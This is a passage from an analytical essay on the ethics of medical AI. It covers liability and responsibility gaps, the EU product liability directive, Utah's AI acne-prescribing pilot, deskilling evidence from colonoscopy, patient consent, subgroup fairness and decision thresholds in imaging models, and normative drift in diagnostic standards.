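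*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) makes the best case that no responsibility gap exists. On this view, a gap could arise only if the AI had some form of agency, so that it might be morally responsible for an outcome. Medical AI has no agency, so responsibility divides as it does for any other complex technology. The designer is responsible for how the system performs, the physician and the institution share responsibility for using it, and the treating physician is responsible for acting on its output, possibly even when the system behaves in a way nobody anticipated.

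That last part is hard on the physician, who may have had no way to tell that the output was wrong. The difficult case is when the developer tested the system properly, the hospital introduced it carefully, the doctor weighed its output sensibly, and the patient was still harmed. Well-tested drugs already produce such cases, and most people would call them misfortunes. The question of who compensates the patient remains. Berz suggests that no-fault compensation may suit areas where opacity makes it impractical to prove who was responsible. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* proposes collective insurance or funds, along with a system for investigating accidents.

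Sharing responsibility may also affect how well doctors diagnose. In Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), 96 physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise their answers. Physicians who were told that they bore full responsibility gave the right final answer about 60% of the time, close to the control group's 59%. Those who were told that they shared it equally with the AI's developers were right 50% of the time, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07). Their confidence also matched their accuracy significantly less well than the control group's did. A fourth group, reminded of responsibility when they and the AI disagreed, was right 72% of the time.

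The physicians who shared responsibility also agreed with the AI and changed their answers more often than those who bore all of it. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the defensive-medicine argument. However, each group had only 24 members, and the physicians could not be sued over their answers in a simulation.

### What the new European rules change

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Software, including AI, will then count as a product. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that software makers will be liable for damage even if they were not at fault, and that a faulty update or a missing security update can be enough to make them liable. Member states must write the directive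 into national law, and on 4 December the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament.

If an AI system's opacity prevents a patient from proving that it was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, the patient may sue the doctor or the hospital instead, as *Explainability matters* points out. Under the directive's new rules, courts must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, according to a lawyers' account published by Chambers.

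However, a wrong output is not necessarily a defect. Software that misses 5% of cancers, as its maker said it would, may be working as intended. National negligence law also still governs the doctor's own conduct. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The directive might not have helped clinicians much. Berz criticises it for assuming that cases in which a doctor acts on an AI system's advice raise no special difficulties.

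### Taking the clinician out

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 gradually removes the prescribing clinician. *Becker's Hospital Review* (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the state had allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription and so is still in the position that Grote and Berens describe. For the next 400, the physician reviews decisions only after the prescriptions are issued. After that, the physician reviews only a weekly sample, so many patients may receive a prescription that no clinician has checked.

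At that stage no treating physician is left to practise defensive medicine or to answer for acting on the output. More of the responsibility presumably falls on the company and on those who approved the arrangement. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey of clinicians about AI prescribing, suggests that they would divide responsibility partly by what the AI disclosed. When an AI prescribed without alerting a clinician, respondents held its developer more responsible if the AI's confidence was high than if it was low. When the AI alerted a clinician who then agreed with it, they held the clinician more responsible if the AI had reported low confidence. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so Utah is trying the arrangement where mistakes should be relatively minor.

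### Deskilling

Grote and Berens make no argument about deskilling, the loss of a professional's own ability through reliance on a tool, although discussions of medical AI often group it with their concerns. A deskilled clinician does worse when the software is switched off, which is a different problem from being gullible and trusting its output too readily.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for spotting polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval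 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed over those months could explain the fall. For example, the doctors were busier, as the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including the 734 done with AI. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. If the software helps at all, either their skill dropped sharply in a very short time or the patients or working conditions had changed too. Three months is also too short to distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a habit of waiting for the software to mark the polyp.

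In the more recent teleradiology survey, only 4 of 65 radiologists said they looked less thoroughly at scans the AI had marked negative. That is weak reassurance, because a doctor whose attention has slipped may not notice. A better test would compare doctors at hospitals that adopt such software with doctors at similar hospitals that wait, and measure both groups' performance without it.

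## Patients' consent, unequal risks and the definition of disease

Grote and Berens worry that opaque algorithms will leave patients too poorly informed to give proper consent to treatment. They start from an argument by the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall about Watson, IBM's cancer program. Watson sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival, as Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela recount in *Ethics of medical AI*.

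McDougall objected that such a ranking imposes a value the patient may not share. A patient with advanced cancer may prefer less suffering to a longer life, but her preference is considered only after the list has been made. Because the list looks like a medical finding, she and her doctor may also not notice that it depends on a choice between values. McDougall feared a return to paternalism, with "computer knows best" replacing "doctor knows best".

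Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, raised three objections to McDougall's argument. Watson uses machine learning, which Di Nucci considers less alarming than the term "AI" suggests. Such systems could learn to take individual preferences into account, probably better than an overworked oncologist. And Watson only advises, while the doctor and patient still decide. McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, replied that her argument was never apocalyptic and that these systems bring both risks and opportunities.

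The first objection makes little difference, since a ranking by survival favours a long life whatever the software is called. The second is about what a better system could do, and McDougall herself had called for systems that adapt to each patient's values. The third is more serious, because doctors also present patients with ranked options, as Di Nucci points out, and a good doctor can reorder Watson's list after talking to the patient. But Di Nucci also worries that including the patient's wishes would make Watson's advice "not purely medical". This assumes that a ranking by survival is purely medical, which McDougall denies.

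### What a patient needs to know

Grote and Berens think McDougall is basically right and that opacity makes the problem worse. If a patient learns neither the reasons for a diagnosis nor how certain it is, she may be unable to give proper consent, and consent may become a legal formality. They ask which information from the algorithm she needs and which a doctor may leave out, but don't answer.

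Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, say that for a doctor and patient to decide together, the doctor must understand the patient's condition and the options, base her advice on evidence she has reason to trust, weigh the benefits and harms, and explain them clearly. They argue that an opaque algorithm undermines all four, because a doctor who can't explain its output has to ask the patient for blind trust.

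This standard may be too demanding. Patients regularly consent to drugs whose workings are unexplained, like those Grote and Berens mention, and their consent seems valid as long as they know how often a drug helps and what harm it may do. By the same standard, a patient can consent without knowing how an algorithm reached a diagnosis, but she does need to know how likely it is to be wrong. An overconfident score misleads her much as an inflated success rate for a drug would. Grote and Berens's argument about confidence is therefore stronger than their argument about reasons. Reasons can still be useful to the patient. If she hears that the diagnosis depends on a mark on her arm, she can say that it is an old scar.

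Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, goes further and argues that clinicians need not tell patients that they use machine learning to support their decisions. Hatherley rejects four arguments for disclosure:

- The software carries risks, such as bias and poor performance in new settings. Hatherley replies that hospitals should reduce these risks or not use the software, and that nobody expects doctors to disclose their own implicit biases.
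- Patients have a right to refuse AI because of rational concerns about its effect on society. Hatherley thinks that such a right would be far too broad, since it would let patients refuse any healthcare practice that raised similar concerns.
- Many patients might decide differently if they knew. In a homophobic society, Hatherley answers, many patients might also decide differently if they knew that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them.
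- Hidden values and opacity threaten patients' autonomy. Hatherley points out that textbooks contain values too, and that a doctor who discloses her use of an opaque system still can't explain its output.

Hatherley also warns that disclosure could protect hospitals and developers more than patients, because hospitals and developers could point to it when a badly designed or misused system caused harm. This is close to Grote and Berens's fear that consent will become a formality. The two positions are more compatible than they look, because a doctor could tell her patient that the diagnosis is about 80% certain without mentioning the software.

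Hatherley considers the threat from hidden values negligible as long as the clinician knows which values a system contains, but Grote and Berens argue that clinicians often can't know this. Hatherley's argument also covers only software that supports a clinician's decision, so it doesn't apply to the later stages of Utah's acne pilot, in which the AI prescribes before any physician has looked at the case.

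### What an average can hide

On fairness, Grote and Berens argue that an algorithm can be accurate on average but much less accurate for a minority. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The algorithm's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, is 95% for the majority and 70% for the minority. Its overall sensitivity is 92.5%, which doesn't show the difference between the groups. It misses 45 of the 900 majority patients and 30 of the 100 minority patients, so a sick patient from the minority is six times as likely to be missed.

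Grote and Berens mostly blame training data that lack diversity. An algorithm trained on data from middle-aged Westerners may do worse for patients of East Asian ancestry, and one trained on pictures of light skin may miss disease on dark skin. Grote and Keeling, in *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, add that the data may reflect doctors' biases, or that developers may choose the wrong thing to predict. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used American algorithm that estimated patients' need for care from their healthcare costs. Because Black patients had less access to care, their costs were lower, so at any given risk score they were considerably sicker than white patients. Adding more Black patients to the data would not have fixed this.

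Grote and Berens propose that developers validate algorithms separately for different groups. They also suggest that hospitals might compensate patients in disadvantaged groups by requiring a second opinion from a colleague. That would help only if the colleague was better at diagnosing those patients than the algorithm, and a dermatologist who trained mainly on light skin might not be. The patients might also have to wait longer.

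More diverse data would address one cause directly, but privacy law often makes such data hard to collect, and Grote and Berens think there are good reasons for that law. Grote and Keeling describe the resulting dilemma for minorities, who face either more wrong diagnoses or a greater risk to their privacy. A hospital in Central Europe, for example, will probably have few Black patients, so a developer would have to collect data from a larger share of them than of white patients. If someone later identified the people in the data, an employer or insurer might learn of their genetic risks.

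### From the algorithm's output to the clinician's decision

In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling argue that the fairness of the clinician's final decision matters morally, rather than the fairness of the algorithm's output. Their main example is a study of knee pain by Pierson and colleagues. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in a white British population. In the United States, Black patients and poorer patients report more pain than others, and most of the difference remains when researchers compare knees of similar severity.

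Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they used X-rays from 2,877 people for training and from another 1,295 for validation. The network's scores accounted for much more of the gap in pain than the radiologists' grades did. Since the grade influences who is eligible for surgery, the new measure might give more Black patients access to it. But nobody knows which features of the knee the network responds to. Grote and Keeling warn that more surgery could do more harm than good if the extra pain comes from stress or physically demanding work.

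Grote and Keeling then imagine that the network is right about 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients, while the clinician is right about 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients. By the usual measures, both are unfair. Grote and Keeling expect that averaging their pain scores would give the right answer for about 80% of each group. This is fair but unimpressive, because the clinician would do equally well by tossing a coin whenever she and the network disagreed. If the network assessed the Black patients and the clinician the white patients, accuracy would be 90% for both groups, but Grote and Keeling reject this as degrading. They prefer that the clinician defer only when she is unsure and the network is confident. They expect this to reach about 90% for both groups too, provided that the clinician and the network are both well calibrated. Grote and Berens had said in 2020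 that clinicians and networks are usually not well calibrated.

A fair algorithm can also lead to unfair decisions. Grote and Keeling cite an experiment in criminal justice in which people who saw an algorithm's risk scores tended to adjust them upwards for Black defendants and downwards for white ones. Grote and Keeling knew of no similar study in healthcare.

Clinicians and developers also have to decide what "fair" means, because common statistical measures of fairness conflict when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people in both groups. Each group has 1,000 members, of whom 200 are ill in group A and 100 in group B. In group A, the test correctly flags 180 people and wrongly flags 80, so 69% of its positive results are right. In group B, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 90, so only 50% are right.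 To reach 69% in group B while still detecting 90% of cases, the test could wrongly flag only 40 of the 900 healthy people, or 4.4%, and the false alarm rates would then differ between the groups. Only a perfect test could equalise the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the share of positive results that are right.

### What recent tests have found

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, suggest that many racial gaps arise from the threshold, the score above which an algorithm calls an image positive. They tested 117 chest X-ray models on data from two hospitals that recorded patients' race. Within each hospital, no model was significantly better for one racial group than another at ranking X-rays with a given finding above those without it. But with the same threshold for every group, false alarm rates differed significantly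 between groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

When scores run higher in one group than in another, a shared threshold tends to produce more false alarms in the first group and more missed cases in the second. In 2024, *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* reported that chest X-ray models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, especially in groups such as Black women. Missed cases also depend on the threshold, so this finding may reflect the same problem.

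These results complicate Grote and Berens's explanation. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when the part of the model that processes images was trained on racially balanced data. They suggest that developers and hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, although they didn't test whether changing the thresholds would work. A hospital that set separate thresholds would also have to justify treating two patients with the same score differently because of their race.

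Thresholds do not explain every gap. In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, a model was somewhat better at ranking white patients by risk than at ranking Black patients (0.901 against 0.870, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The study attributes such gaps to uneven representation in the data. But the data also contained more men than women, and the model was no better at ranking men.

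Breast screening has produced more encouraging results. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's software on past mammograms from 115,973 women in the NHS. It detected 54.1% of cancers, including some that doctors didn't find until later, up to 39 months afterwards, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. They found no systematic disparities by age, ethnicity or deprivation. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* came closer to testing the final decision by simulating the use of AI as a second reader on 306,839 British mammograms. For every ethnic group, a human and AI together did about as well as two human readers, or better.

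Even studies of this size provide little evidence about small groups. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the sensitivity of Google's software was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's. If cancer was as common among them as in the whole study, about 20 of them had it, and the software missed one more case than the first reader did. In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cases of cancer. Grote and Berens's first remedy, validation by subgroup, therefore works least well for the smallest minorities.

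Developers may also check the wrong groups. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 24,427 mammograms and found about twice the usual false alarm rate in women with previous breast surgery or markers left by a biopsy. A breakdown by race and age would not have revealed this. Grote and Keeling argue that a gap in accuracy is not always unjust, and they would see nothing morally wrong if an algorithm merely did worse for golfers. Women who have had breast surgery are a harder case, because they are not a traditionally disadvantaged group but may already be anxious about cancer.

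### Normative alignment

The last problem in the paper is normative alignment, Grote and Berens's term for a hospital's standards drifting towards those built into its algorithm. Psychiatry offers a good example. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual allows a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder six months after a death, while the American Psychiatric Association's manual requires twelve months for adults. Suppose that psychiatrists in one country use the six-month rule and those in another use the twelve-month rule, and that a hospital in the second country buys software that learned from diagnoses made in the first. Grote and Berens describe three mechanisms that could shift its standards:

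- Deference: A woman whose husband died eight months ago comes to the hospital. The software classes her as ill, her psychiatrist accepts this, and she starts treatment that the hospital would not have offered her before.
- A shared epistemic background: A psychiatrist who wants to judge for herself still has to know what the software's categories mean. To interpret a score of 0.8 for the disorder, she has to think in terms of the six-month rule.
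- Standardised data: The hospital has to label its records in the same way as other hospitals so that developers can combine them. If the common label follows the six-month rule, later software will learn that rule from this hospital's patients too.

The rule that grief becomes an illness after six months is implicit in the training data, so the psychiatrists may not notice the change, which nobody at the hospital has decided to make.

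Grote and Berens connect this to a debate about what disease is. Naturalists think that disease is a matter of biological fact, such as a biological dysfunction on Christopher Boorse's influential account. Normativists think that calling a condition a disease involves a value judgement, often about who should receive treatment. A naturalist would ask whether something in the grieving woman isn't working as it should, while a normativist would also ask whether medicine ought to treat her kind of suffering. Grote and Berens side with the normativists, at least for decisions in practice, so they think that software that imports a definition of disease also imports values.

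Grote and Berens also wonder whether algorithms could help naturalists by showing what is statistically normal in very large populations. That seems unlikely to settle the matter, because data could show how many widows still grieve intensely after eight months, but not how unusual grief must be to count as a disorder. Naturalists still have reason to worry about normative alignment, since a hospital could just as easily import a factual mistake about which conditions are dysfunctions.

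### Is the drift new?

Grote and Berens compare machine learning with evidence-based medicine, the earlier movement to base treatment on a hierarchy of research methods. Both are meant to reduce uncertainty by setting common standards of evidence, and both leave clinicians to work out what follows for the individual patient. But evidence-based medicine came from within healthcare, while technology companies and computer science departments drive much of the work on machine learning.

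Any shared guideline can also spread one institution's values to others. A hospital that adopted the World Health Organization's manual would start diagnosing grief at six months, even if it used no software. But its psychiatrists could read the rule, object to it and keep their own. If the rule were built into an algorithm, they might have to discover it before they could object.

Doctors do sometimes notice when software applies standards different from their own, as the case of Watson shows. IBM developed Watson with oncologists at a cancer centre in New York, and researchers then compared its advice with that of doctors in India and Thailand. Di Nucci and colleagues quote one study in which Watson and local oncologists agreed on 83% of cases overall but only 78% of stomach cancers, partly because the oncologists preferred guidelines from outside the United States. Watson still applied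 the New York standards, but the local doctors had not adopted them. However, the researchers were looking for disagreements, and doctors in a busy hospital may not be. IBM also advertised Watson's high rate of agreement with doctors, which would rise if doctors gradually adopted its standards.

Flaws in written standards can also go unnoticed. Any radiologist can look up the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, but doctors had used it for decades before Pierson and colleagues showed how much of Black patients' pain it failed to explain. They found the problem by comparing the scale's grades with the pain patients reported. Similarly, a hospital could monitor normative alignment by having its clinicians diagnose a sample of patients without the software each year and checking whether their definitions of disease had changed.
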